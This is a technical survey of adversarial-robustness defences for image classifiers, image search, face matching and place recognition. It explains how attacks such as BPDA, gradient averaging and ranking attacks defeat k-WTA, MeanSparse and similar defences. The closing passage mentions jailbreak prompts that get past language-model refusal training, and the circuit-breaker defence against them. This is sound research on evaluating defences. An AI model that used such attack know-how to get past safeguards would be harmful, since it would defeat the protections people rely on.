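On CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP beats TRADES by 0.18 points under AutoAttack, or 18 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, two of the other methods are more robust than Adv-DPNP. Adv-DPNP has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, beating TRADES by 3.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 points on CIFAR-100 without being less robust. However, Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues tuned their own loss weights on each dataset and took the other methods' settings from earlier papers.

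AutoAttack should be fairly reliable here. Since the prototypes have equal lengths, the class with the highest logit also has the nearest prototype, so ordinary attacks on the logits also target the distances. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also ran PGD on the combined loss, which left 53.39% accuracy, compared with 53.68% for PGD on cross-entropy. Both figures are well above the AutoAttack result, so this adaptive attack adds little evidence.

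The geometry of the features improved far more than the robustness. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between two class vectors was 94.5 degrees, compared with 64.9 for adversarial training, and the largest possible value for ten classes is about 96. The features of attacked images were also more compact, relative to the distances between classes, than with any other method compared. Robust accuracy was only one point higher than with adversarial training, so nearly perfect spacing between the classes evidently leaves most of the remaining errors in place.

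The paper has no experiments that remove one term at a time, so we can't tell whether the clean-only prototypes, the spacing or the term borrowed from TRADES produced the gain. Khan and colleagues describe adversarial training as the most effective defence in practice, even though their own prototype classifier doesn't use it.

### The alignment and exclusion method

Zhou and colleagues report a much larger gain. Their method, ANCRA, reached 59.70% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, compared with 52.48% for the best ResNet-18 they list from RobustBench that was trained without extra data. ANCRA aims for what they call exclusion, keeping the features of different classes apart, and alignment, keeping an image's clean and attacked features together.

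The exclusion loss acts only when the network gives an image and its negative the same class $h$. The loss is $\sqrt{p_h\,p^o_h}$, where $p_h$ and $p^o_h$ are the probabilities of that class for the image and the negative. If the network gives the class "cat" a probability of 0.8 for a cat image and 0.5 for an attacked dog image, the loss is 0.63. Lowering the dog image's probability of "cat" to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.4. In the experiments, training holds the cat's prediction fixed and changes only the dog's, because pushing the cat away from the dog could move the cat into a third class.

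Alignment uses a step called reverse attention. The network first classifies the image as usual, then multiplies each feature by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, and classifies the result again. During training, it uses the weights for the true class instead.

A small example shows why this step can mislead an attack. Take two features, $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0.9$, and two classes, A with weights (1, −1) and B with weights (−1, 1). The first pass gives logits of 0.1 and −0.1, which narrowly favour A. Multiplying the features by A's weights gives (1, −0.9), and the second pass gives logits of 1.9 and −1.9, so A now appears to win easily. A's final logit is $f_1 + f_2$, so an attack on the final scores pushes both features down equally. But the choice of class depends on which feature is larger, so lowering both equally doesn't change it.

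The published results fit this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues combined ANCRA with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy was higher under 40 steps of PGD (89.03%) than on clean images (85.10%), so the attack clearly failed. They also added reverse attention to three trained networks without further training. Accuracy under PGD rose by 18 to 31 points, even though adversarial examples that fool the first pass should usually still fool the second.

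Zhou and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, which also target the probabilities from the first pass. Making PGD adaptive lowered accuracy from 89.03% to 54.43% for the version based on ordinary adversarial training, and from 82.96% to 61.68% for the one based on TRADES. An adaptive C&W attack was weaker, leaving the TRADES version at 72.36%. C&W was slightly stronger than PGD on plain TRADES, so the adaptive C&W attack probably wasn't working properly.

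They ran an adaptive AutoAttack only on two larger networks:

| Network | TRADES | TRADES with ANCRA |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 51.11% | 51.85% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 50.79% | 51.99% |

The 59.70% comes from the standard AutoAttack, whose four parts all rely on the final scores. Larger networks are usually more robust, so the small ResNet is very unlikely to really be almost 8 points better than these two. The gain from ANCRA is probably closer to the 0.7 and 1.2 points measured here.

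The training settings also weakened the baseline. Zhou and colleagues measured 45.44% accuracy for TRADES under AutoAttack, while Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured 49.00% with the same network design. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 in their main experiments. When they trained TRADES at 0.1, its accuracy under PGD rose from 48.40% to 52.17%.

The exclusion loss may still help without reverse attention. Adding it alone to TRADES raised accuracy from 48.40% to 54.18% under PGD and from 47.59% to 49.84% under C&W, and raised clean accuracy by nearly two points. Zhou and colleagues don't report an AutoAttack result for this version, although standard AutoAttack would suit it much better than the full method.

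## Limiting, pruning and suppressing hidden activations

Some defences restrict what hidden units pass on instead of rearranging the classes. Two early methods, k-winners-take-all and stochastic activation pruning, lost most of their reported robustness under attacks designed for them. MeanSparse, a later method, seems to have made two leading networks slightly less robust. The evidence on channel-wise activation suppressing is conflicting.

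### k-winners-take-all

Hidden layers normally use ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU with k-WTA, which keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. k is a fixed share of the layer's size, usually 10% or 20%. At 10%, a layer with 64 channels of 32×32 values keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 outputs.

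Take a layer with six values and k = 3, followed by a unit with weights (1, −1, 2, −2, 1, 1). A tiny change to the image lowers the third value by 0.01 and raises the fourth by 0.01:

| | Layer's values | Values passed on | Next unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (5, 4, 3.01, 3.00, 1, −2) | (5, 4, 3.01, 0, 0, 0) | 7.02 |
| After | (5, 4, 3.00, 3.01, 1, −2) | (5, 4, 0, 3.01, 0, 0) | −5.02 |

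The third and fourth values have swapped ranks, and the output has jumped by 12.04. With ReLU, the output would have moved from 2.02 to 1.98.

The gradient doesn't account for the jump. Before the change, the unit's output depends on the third value with a slope of 2 and doesn't depend on the fourth, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02. The gradient is accurate only for changes too small to alter which values survive. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer, even a small change to the input very probably alters the surviving set. In a deep network, a jump in one layer also changes which values survive in later layers.

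None of this removes adversarial examples, because a jump can move an image into the wrong class as easily as it can keep it in the right one. Xiao and colleagues doubt that anyone can eliminate adversarial examples from an accurate network, and aim instead to make them hard to find.

Training also relies on gradients, but these networks can still learn. Xiao and colleagues explain that different images activate largely separate sets of units in a wide layer, so a weight update changes which units stay active for only a few images, and the average loss still falls smoothly. Training is slow when fewer than 20% of the values are kept, so they start with a larger share and reduce it in small steps. Below about 10%, both clean and robust accuracy drop steeply.

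They tested 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The k-WTA networks here keep 10% of the values, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks:

| Training | Activation | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Clean images only | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial training | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% |
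| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA | 76.6% | 55.0% |

Xiao and colleagues knew that attackers had broken other defences that masked gradients, but argued that BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function in the backward pass, would fail here because its errors would build up from layer to layer. They also found that their white-box attacks beat black-box ones, but the black-box attacks all transferred adversarial examples from another network, and none queried the defended network directly. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such transfers usually succeed less than half the time, even between two networks of the same design, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

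### How the k-WTA defence failed

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the true class's lead over the other classes as the input moved in a random direction. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again within a 0.1% change to the input.

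The successful attack estimated the slope of the loss over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, it tested 20,000 copies of the image with random noise about as large as the perturbation budget, then moved in the direction that raised the loss on average. Averaging over the copies smooths out the jumps, much as averaging over training images does when the network learns. The attack requires a lot of computation, about two million evaluations per image, but it reduced accuracy to 0% for the network trained on clean images and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

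The second figure is far below what adversarial training achieves with ordinary activations, probably because PGD also generates the training examples and finds only weak attacks on a k-WTA network.

A separate test on another design gave a similar result. RobustBench lists a 121-layer k-WTA DenseNet with 79.28% clean accuracy and 18.50% under AutoAttack. One run of APGD on cross-entropy and 30 runs of Square Attack lowered the second figure to 7.40%. The jumps don't disrupt Square Attack as they do PGD, and because the surface is so uneven, each new run has another chance of finding an adversarial example. The 7.40% may still be too high, because nobody seems to have run the 20,000-copy attack on this network.

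### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, randomly chooses which activations to keep, favouring larger values. If a layer's values are 6, 3 and 1, each draw picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The defence draws again every time the network runs, so an attacker can't know in advance which activations it will keep.

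Expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many runs, removes most of this protection. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained their own pruning network, apparently with adversarial training. Its accuracy was 46.35% under 20-step PGD and 19.98% when the attack averaged gradients. Their plain adversarially trained network scored 46.50% under PGD, so pruning hadn't helped even against the weaker attack. They also trained a k-WTA network, and averaging gradients lowered its accuracy from 50.72% to 16.72%.

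### Channel-wise activation suppressing

Bai and colleagues' own method works on channels. A convolutional layer applies many learned filters to the image, and each filter's output forms one channel. The last block of an 18-layer ResNet has 512 channels.

Bai and colleagues compared channels on clean and attacked images and noticed two differences. Attacks raised the activations overall, and they also switched on many channels that clean images of the same class rarely used. Adversarial training mostly corrected the first difference but left some of the rarely used channels active. Channel-wise activation suppressing, or CAS, tries to turn these down:

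1. Average each channel over the whole image.
2. Pass the averages to a small auxiliary classifier, which has one weight per channel for each class.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight for the true class during training, or for the auxiliary classifier's predicted class during testing.
4. Pass the result to the rest of the network.

Training minimises the cross-entropy losses of both the auxiliary classifier and the full network on attacked images.

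CAS weakens an attack until the auxiliary classifier makes a mistake, and then strengthens it. Suppose an image of a truck gives three channels averages of (3, 1, 1), and the auxiliary weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0) for truck and (0.1, 0.9, 0.6) for bird. Truck scores 2.5 and bird 1.8, so the network uses the truck weights and passes on (2.4, 0.1, 0). If an attack raises the second channel to 1.5, truck still wins, and the value passed on for that channel grows by only 0.05. But if the attack raises the channel to 2, bird wins by 2.7 to 2.6. The network then uses the bird weights and passes on (0.3, 1.8, 0.6), so the first channel, which provided most of the evidence for truck, falls from 2.4 to 0.3.

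Zhou and colleagues later called this reweighting reverse attention, and it caused similar problems for attacks on the final scores. Bai and colleagues report these results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The first three columns are for the network at the end of training, and the last is for the best checkpoint saved during training.

| Training | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack, end | AutoAttack, best |
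|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.50% | 48.97% | 41.90% | 46.58% |
| With CAS | 48.88% | 53.33% | 44.74% | 47.40% |
| TRADES | 52.80% | 50.90% | 47.46% | 48.28% |
| With CAS | 55.99% | 67.17% | 48.38% | 48.40% |
| MART | 52.67% | 49.44% | 45.45% | 47.06% |
| With CAS | 54.37% | 63.16% | 46.39% | 48.45% |

Adding CAS to TRADES raises accuracy by 16 points under C&W but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack, or 0.1 for the best saved network. Under an attack that uses only the network's outputs, accuracy was 83.32% with CAS and 45.05% without it. Bai and colleagues attribute the higher figures to wider margins between classes. But AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about half of the images on which the output-only attack failed, so those failures were mostly due to poor search.

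Adversarial training gains the most from CAS under AutoAttack, with an increase of 2.8 points at the end of training. Much of this gain disappears if the comparison uses the best saved networks instead of the final ones. Networks often overfit late in adversarial training, and their robust accuracy on new images falls. Keeping the best network raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training by 4.7 points, more than CAS did.

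### Attacking the auxiliary classifier

Bai and colleagues did adapt PGD to their defence by adding the auxiliary classifier's loss, with the same weight as in training. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tried several weights on their own CAS network, which seems to have had auxiliary classifiers at two depths. Under 20 steps of PGD, accuracy was:

| Weight on the auxiliary losses | Accuracy |
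|---|---|
| 0 | 88.45% |
| 0.1 | 61.36% |
| 1 | 52.86% |
| 2 | 49.76% |
| 10 | 47.47% |
| 100 | 47.04% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 45.29% |

The network's clean accuracy was 86.73%, so PGD with a weight of 0 corrected some of its mistakes. Adversarial training alone scored 46.62%, so CAS appears to gain 3.1 points at a weight of 2, close to the 2.4 that Bai and colleagues measured. When the attack targets only the first auxiliary classifier, CAS is 1.3 points behind.

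Yan and colleagues also ran two parts of AutoAttack, APGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 images. Accuracy was 42.70% with CAS and 44.00% with adversarial training. CAS was also slightly behind on a larger network and on the SVHN house-number dataset. The two groups disagree on whether CAS helps or hurts. Bai and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from another adaptive attack, which also targeted the auxiliary classifier. Accuracy under this attack was 46.27% with CAS, compared with 43.35% for adversarial training under the standard version of the attack. Bai and colleagues got their best results with a single auxiliary classifier in the last block, so Yan and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of CAS.

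Both groups found that CAS raised clean accuracy, by 2.5 points in one set of tests and 2.2 in the other. CAS may be more useful for this than for robustness.

### Choosing channels from the top two classes

CIFS, a competing method from Yan and colleagues, tries to avoid depending on a single predicted class. It also uses an auxiliary classifier, but it measures how strongly each channel raises the combined score of the two most likely classes. It converts these measurements into non-negative multipliers, which are near zero for channels that count against both classes.

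A network that selects channels for its two top-ranked classes will often keep those it needs to classify an attacked image correctly, because the true class is usually one of the two. An adversarially trained ResNet ranked the true class first for 46.62% of images under PGD, and first or second for 71.71%. The accuracy of CIFS under adaptive PGD was 51.23% with the top two classes, 47.24% with only the top one and 49.91% with the top three.

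On the 2,000-image AutoAttack test, CIFS gained 2.2 points over adversarial training, using networks from the end of training. Under 100 steps of PGD, CIFS led by 4 points at the end of training, but the best saved networks scored 49.76% with CIFS and 49.47% without it. On a larger network, the best version of plain adversarial training scored 54.17%, compared with 52.03% for CIFS. CIFS seems mainly to prevent the late decline in robustness. When Yan and colleagues combined it with TRADES, accuracy fell from 48.83% to 43.65%, so the benefit depends on the form of adversarial training.

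### MeanSparse

MeanSparse (2024) requires no further training of the network's weights. It adds an operation to a network that has already undergone adversarial training. For a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the operation replaces each activation $a$ with

$$m(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where α sets the width of the band around the mean. The idea is that small variations around the mean say little about the class, but an attacker can add up many of them. Removing them should weaken the attack and have little effect on clean accuracy.

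Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is 0.4. The band then runs from 1.8 to 2.2:

| Activation | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.15 | 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After MeanSparse | 1.2 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

MeanSparse blocks some changes to activations and amplifies others. If an attack moves the second activation from 1.9 to 2.1, the next layer's input doesn't change. But if it moves the third from 2.15 to 2.25, that activation leaves the band and its output jumps from 2 to 2.25, so a change of 0.1 becomes one of 0.25.

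It also hides useful directions from an attacker. The output is constant inside the band, so its derivative is zero and the gradient doesn't show whether raising the activation from 2.15 to above 2.2 would help the attack. With BPDA, the attacker treats this derivative as 1 and can keep pushing the activation until it leaves the band.

RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 networks with MeanSparse, along with the networks they are based on. For the MeanSparse versions, the last column comes from both forms of APGD with BPDA:

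| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| With MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| With MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under standard AutoAttack, MeanSparse adds 1.6 points to the first network and 1.0 to the second, and its developers presented the 72.08% as a new record. Under BPDA, the networks with MeanSparse score 0.6 and 2.1 points below the originals. The entire apparent gain came from images that had adversarial examples AutoAttack couldn't find.

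MeanSparse starts from an already trained network, so differences between training runs can't explain the result, although they might with a triplet or prototype loss. The original networks have no MeanSparse operation for BPDA to bypass, and AutoAttack is usually accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks, so their AutoAttack figures are the right ones to compare. MeanSparse therefore probably does slight harm, at least at the settings used here.

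Square Attack could in principle have exposed the problem, but it is usually much weaker than APGD on adversarially trained networks, so it can miss many of the adversarial examples that APGD misses because of masking. The masking was also mild. An attack that fails on an extra 1% or 2% of images doesn't produce the obvious warning signs seen with k-WTA, yet most add-ons to adversarial training claim gains of about that size. MeanSparse's reported gain on ImageNet was even smaller, from 59.56% to 59.64%. BPDA removed 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10, so a gain of 0.08 points under standard AutoAttack is no evidence that MeanSparse helps.

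### Attacking the hidden layers during training

Latent-layer adversarial training leaves the activations unrestricted and instead trains the later layers to withstand attacks that change them. The method runs an image through the network up to a chosen hidden layer, uses gradients to find a small change to that layer's output that raises the loss, and trains the network to give the right answer despite the change. It also includes adversarial training on the images themselves. Researchers have since applied the same idea to the hidden states of language models.

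A limit on changes to hidden activations is harder to choose than a limit on pixels. If the limit is fixed, the network can weaken the hidden attack by scaling up its features, without becoming more robust to attacks on the image. A limit based on how far real attacks move the features would avoid this, but it may still allow hidden changes that no allowed change to the image could produce, and the network would be trained to resist them needlessly.

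The method adds no operation to the finished network, so it introduces no rounding, randomness or jumps that could hinder attacks. RobustBench lists a network from *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) with 87.80% clean accuracy and 49.12% under AutoAttack. It is 5.1 points more robust than the Madry group's network of the same design, with no loss of clean accuracy. The triplet method TLA has a smaller lead of 3.4 points.

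It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from the hidden attacks. In Yan and colleagues' tests, choosing the best network from a single training run instead of the last changed the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by 4.8 points on one design and 7.1 on another, under 100 steps of PGD. A different training schedule could therefore account for all 5.1 points. TRADES, which doesn't attack hidden layers, is still about 4 points ahead with the same design.

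## Triplet losses in image search, face matching and language models

An image search system embeds the query and returns the database images with the closest embeddings, so an attacker has to move one embedding past another rather than change class scores. Without a defence, changes too small to notice can push the right match out of first place almost every time. Adversarial training with triplets restores part of the lost accuracy, but if the attacks used in training are too strong, the network can end up giving every image the same embedding. Similar losses also defend language models by moving the hidden states for harmful requests away from their original directions.

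### Attacks on a ranking

*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses product search to explain what an attacker may want. A seller could alter a product's photograph so that it appears higher in the results, or alter a competitor's photograph so that it appears lower. Someone who intercepts the customer's query image could alter it to promote or demote particular products.

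Face matching has the same weakness. The system compares a new photograph with reference faces and reports the person whose embedding is nearest. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes untargeted and targeted attacks on such systems. With faces, an untargeted attack lets a person avoid recognition, and a targeted one lets them pass as someone else.

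PGD can carry out all these attacks once the attacker has written the goal as a loss on distances. To move a product image $c$ up the results for a query $q$, it changes $c$ so as to lower

$$\sum_x \big[d(q, c) - d(q, x)\big]_+$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $x$ runs over the images in the database. A term is positive only while $x$ is closer to the query than $c$ is, so every term that reaches zero means one more image overtaken. On Stanford Online Products, a collection of product photographs, Zhou and colleagues attacked images that started on average halfway down the ranking. With a budget of 8/255, the attack lifted them into the top 0.1%. The opposite attack sent images from the top 1% almost to the bottom.

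The usual measure of accuracy is recall at 1, the share of queries whose closest database image is a correct match. Panum and colleagues found that PGD reduced it from at least 59.1% to at most 4.0% on three standard datasets. They also attacked an earlier system trained to be robust and found it less robust than reported.

Zhou and colleagues introduced a broader measure, the empirical robustness score, which converts ten attack results to a 0 to 100 scale and averages them. Unlike accuracy under AutoAttack, this score rises whenever any one attack does badly, even if another succeeds on every image.

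### Why the embeddings collapse

A triplet loss depends on three images, so the defender must choose which of them to attack during training. Panum and colleagues change one image in each triplet, because attacking the whole training set at once would take too much computation. They also propose a penalty on the farthest an attack can move an image's embedding. With an attack budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), they report 53.6% recall on the product photographs, compared with 71.8% for the best ordinary network without an attack.

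At larger budgets, training can fail completely. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training, in which PGD raises the triplet loss as far as it can, makes the embeddings collapse to nearly the same point. The loss formula suggests why. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, define the hardness of a triplet as

$$H = d(a, p) - d(a, n)$$

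for an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and a negative $n$. The triplet loss is $[H + \gamma]_+$, and the margin γ is 0.2 in their experiments. Suppose an attack raises $H$ to 0.3, so that the loss is 0.5. If the network gives every image the same embedding, all distances are zero, and the loss is 0.2 whatever the attacker does. Collapsing therefore more than halves the loss. A weaker attack that reaches only $H = -0.1$ gives a loss of 0.1, and collapsing would double it.

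TLA, the triplet method for classifiers, also trains with cross-entropy, which partly protects it from giving every image the same features. Cross-entropy stays high in that case because the network can't tell the classes apart. Retrieval networks often have no classifier because they have to work on bird species or car models that never appeared in training.

The failure can be severe. In *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on bird photographs with strong attacks and no safeguard against it. Recall on unattacked images is about 54% for an undefended network, but it was 7.8% when the training attack changed only the anchor, 4.4% when it changed the positive and the negative, and 0.8% when training alternated between the two.

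### Limiting the training attack

Zhou and colleagues first tried embedding-shifted triplets, in which PGD moves each image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, in any direction. This avoids collapse, but the network learns little from it because the attack may, for example, push a negative away from the anchor and make the triplet easier.

Their second method, anti-collapse triplets, uses PGD to change the positive and the negative so that their embeddings move together, and leaves the anchor unchanged. If the attack succeeds completely, the two distances to the anchor are equal, $H$ is zero, and the loss equals the margin. Training then has to separate the two embeddings again, and collapsing them would not lower the loss. However, the attack needs many steps to bring the embeddings together. On the bird photographs, the robustness score was 5.8 after training with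 2 PGD steps and 31.3 with 8.

Zhou and Patel proposed hardness manipulation, which lets PGD raise the loss directly but stops it once $H$ reaches a chosen target. A target equal to the triplet's existing hardness means ordinary training, and a target of 2, the highest possible value, means a full-strength attack. Many targets in between also caused collapse, including a constant target of 0. The best results came from a target that depends on the loss at the previous training step:

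$$H_{\text{target}} = -\min(\text{previous loss}, \gamma)$$

Early in training, when the loss is 0.2 or more, the target is −0.2 and the attack is mild. When the loss falls to 0.1, the target rises to −0.1. Zhou and Patel also add a term that keeps an anchor closer to its own attacked copy than to another image of the same class.

Collapse-aware triplet decoupling, from Tian and colleagues, uses PGD to attack the anchor in one batch and the positive and negative in the next. Hardness manipulation alters all three images at once, so each embedding needs to move only a little to reach the target. If the target requires $H$ to rise by 0.2 and the embeddings lie on a line, moving each of them by 0.05 is enough. An attack on the anchor alone has to move its embedding by 0.1, away from the positive and towards the negative, so the network learns to resist larger movements.

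To prevent collapse, they stop the attack when a weighted version of hardness reaches zero. The weights favour images close to the anchor, where they expect collapse to appear first. When they trained a network with ordinary hardness instead, it collapsed.

The table compares the methods on CUB (birds), CARS (cars) and SOP (the product photographs), using 18-layer ResNets and a budget of 8/255. "Attacked" is the lowest recall at 1 across three attacks designed to reduce it.

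| Training | CUB clean | CUB attacked | CARS clean | CARS attacked | SOP clean | SOP attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.9% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 62.9% | 0.0% |
| Embedding-shifted triplets | 8.5% | 0.0% | 30.7% | 0.7% | 46.0% | 7.2% |
| Anti-collapse triplets | 27.5% | 9.4% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 47.5% | 21.2% |
| Hardness manipulation | 34.9% | 16.7% | 60.2% | 30.3% | 46.8% | 37.9% |
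| Collapse-aware decoupling | 34.9% | 20.6% | 60.7% | 36.9% | 48.3% | 39.8% |

Each successive method improved recall under attack, with the largest gain between anti-collapse triplets and hardness manipulation. The last method is also slightly faster to train, taking 470 minutes on the bird photographs compared with 550 for hardness manipulation. But the defended networks lose a lot of clean recall on birds and products. They appear to lose very little on cars, though that comparison is not quite fair because the undefended network learned from randomly chosen triplets and hardness manipulation used more difficult ones. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that this choice of triplets accounts for much of their high clean recall.

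The figures under attack are probably too high as well. Each comes from a single attack of 32 PGD steps, and an attacker who could choose the most effective attack for each query would lower them further. One of the three attacks, which moves the query towards the closest wrong image, left even the undefended networks with 6% to 14% recall.

### Scores that reward collapse

A collapsed network, which gives every image the same embedding, is useless for search but can get a respectable robustness score. When Zhou and Patel used the constant target of 0, the network collapsed to 0.8% recall on clean images but scored 29.7. A network trained with anti-collapse triplets for the same number of steps scored 31.3. No attack could move the collapsed network's embeddings, so it received the full 100 points on the part of the score that measures how far attacks move them.

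Tian and colleagues criticise the score for leaving out where each attack started, and propose an adversarial resistance score that measures how far the attack got towards its goal. For an attack on recall, this is the attacked recall divided by the clean recall. Under one attack, their network's recall on birds fell from 34.9% to 21.6%, so it scored 62%. The new score doesn't solve the problem of collapse, so neither score means much without the clean recall. The collapsed network had 1.2% recall under the same attack, slightly above its clean recall, so it would score 150%.

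Tian and colleagues also drop the test that best reveals a collapse. It measures how similar an attack can make the embeddings of two arbitrary images, using the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. They argue that the cosine is unsuitable for networks trained on straight-line distances. But for embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the two measures always agree on which of two pairs is closer.

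On the bird photographs, the attacked cosine was 0.47 with anti-collapse triplets, 0.75 with hardness manipulation and 0.97 with collapse-aware decoupling. In the network trained with collapse-aware decoupling, two birds of different species were on average 0.287 apart before any attack. If the embeddings have length 1, as is usual, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.96. The embedding space had therefore shrunk a great deal, but not enough to ruin the rankings, which depend only on the order of the distances.

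### Certified retrieval

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) computes an ℓ2 radius within which changes to the query are guaranteed not to affect its recall at 1. It smooths the embedding with random noise, which limits the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs.

The size of such a guarantee depends on the noise. If the original embeddings have length 1 and the system averages them over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, K can't exceed about 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, K is at most 3.2. Suppose the smoothed query is 0.4 from its match and 0.8 from the nearest wrong image. The half-gap formula then guarantees a radius of 0.4/6.4, or about 0.06. Changing every value of a 224×224 colour photograph by 8/255 produces a change of length about 12. More noise would enlarge the radius but make the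 embeddings less informative. Certified retrieval therefore covers much smaller changes than the adversarially trained networks are meant to resist.

Two other papers obtain bounds in different ways. *On the Robustness of Metric Learning* (2022) derives an upper limit on how far an attack can raise the loss on a pair of images, and includes that limit in training. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) uses smoothing to certify robustness to changes in what an image shows. One of its tests is finding the right caption for an image, where it counts how often a manipulated caption ranks first. It measures its certified radii in its own space, so they aren't comparable with pixel budgets.

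### Fine-tuning pretrained embeddings

The networks in the table above are small by current standards. Many retrieval systems now start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space so that a photograph lies close to a description of it. Adversarial training can damage what such a model has learned, so most methods try to keep the trained model close to the original.

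*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) describes several of these methods. TeCoA trains CLIP on attacked images with a contrastive loss that uses class labels. PMG-AFT adds a term that keeps the outputs close to those of the original model. FARE needs no labels and trains the model to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original model gave the clean image. LORE makes this closeness an explicit constraint.

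Models trained in this way can also search for similar images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares robust versions of CLIP with the original and with DreamSim, a model built to measure how similar two images look. It uses mean average precision, which covers the whole ranking and not just the first result. Under attack, the original CLIP and DreamSim scored close to zero. The robust versions did much better and lost only a little precision on clean images.

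Kira and colleagues study place recognition, in which a robot or vehicle finds its location by matching a camera image against photographs of known places. They attacked two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, on four benchmarks. A perturbation budget of just 1/255 reduced recall@1 to 0.2% or less.

Their own training method minimises

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{rank}} + \|f(x') - f_0(x)\|^2$$

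where $x$ is a clean query, $x'$ its attacked copy, $f$ the model in training and $f_0$ a frozen copy of the original. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss that the developers of the original models used. $L_{\text{rank}}$ plays the part of a triplet loss. It takes the photograph of the same place that is farthest from the query, and requires the attacked query to be closer to it than to any of the five nearest photographs of other places.

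The last term comes from FARE. Because $f_0$ doesn't change, the clean embedding stays fixed while the attacked one moves towards it. In some contrastive methods, the attacked embedding can drag the clean one away. The term should also discourage collapse, since the original model gave different places different embeddings. As a further precaution, training stops if the nearest neighbours of 256 validation images become too different from those in the original model.

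Kira and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 5 points of clean recall on the validation images. Ordinary adversarial training never met this condition. The table shows each method's most robust version, with recall averaged over the four benchmarks:

| Model and training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, original | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With adversarial training | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
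| With the new method | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |
| BoQ, original | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With adversarial training | 63.4% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| With the new method | 74.3% | 49.8% | 26.0% |

The new method keeps about ten more points of clean recall and is just as robust at 2/255, but it is clearly less robust at 4/255, the budget used in training. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the loss of clean recall was far above 5 points, and it was between 17 and 24 points on two benchmarks with large changes of season or lighting.

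The pull towards the original model mainly protects clean recall. In a version of the method that used the closest matching photograph in $L_{\text{rank}}$, removing the pull lowered clean recall on the MSLS street-level benchmark from 60.4% to 50.0% but raised attacked recall at 4/255 from 10.3% to 19.8%. Using the farthest matching photograph instead improved robustness on all four benchmarks and lowered clean recall by at most 2.5 points.

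The attack directly increases the difference between the distances. This avoids the common mistake of increasing the clipped loss, whose gradient is zero for any query that the model matches confidently. Running the attack for 500 steps instead of 100, or from three starting points, didn't change recall on MSLS. But all these runs used the same loss, and the retests of fixed class centres showed that agreement between such runs is weak evidence that no other loss would work better. Kira and colleagues ran no gradient-free attacks on their trained models.

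### Hidden states for harmful requests

Language models have hidden states too, one vector per layer for each piece of text they process. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but specially written prompts, called jailbreaks, can get past this training. In 2024, Zou and colleagues proposed a defence called circuit breakers, which changes the hidden states that lead to a harmful answer so that the model produces incoherent text instead.

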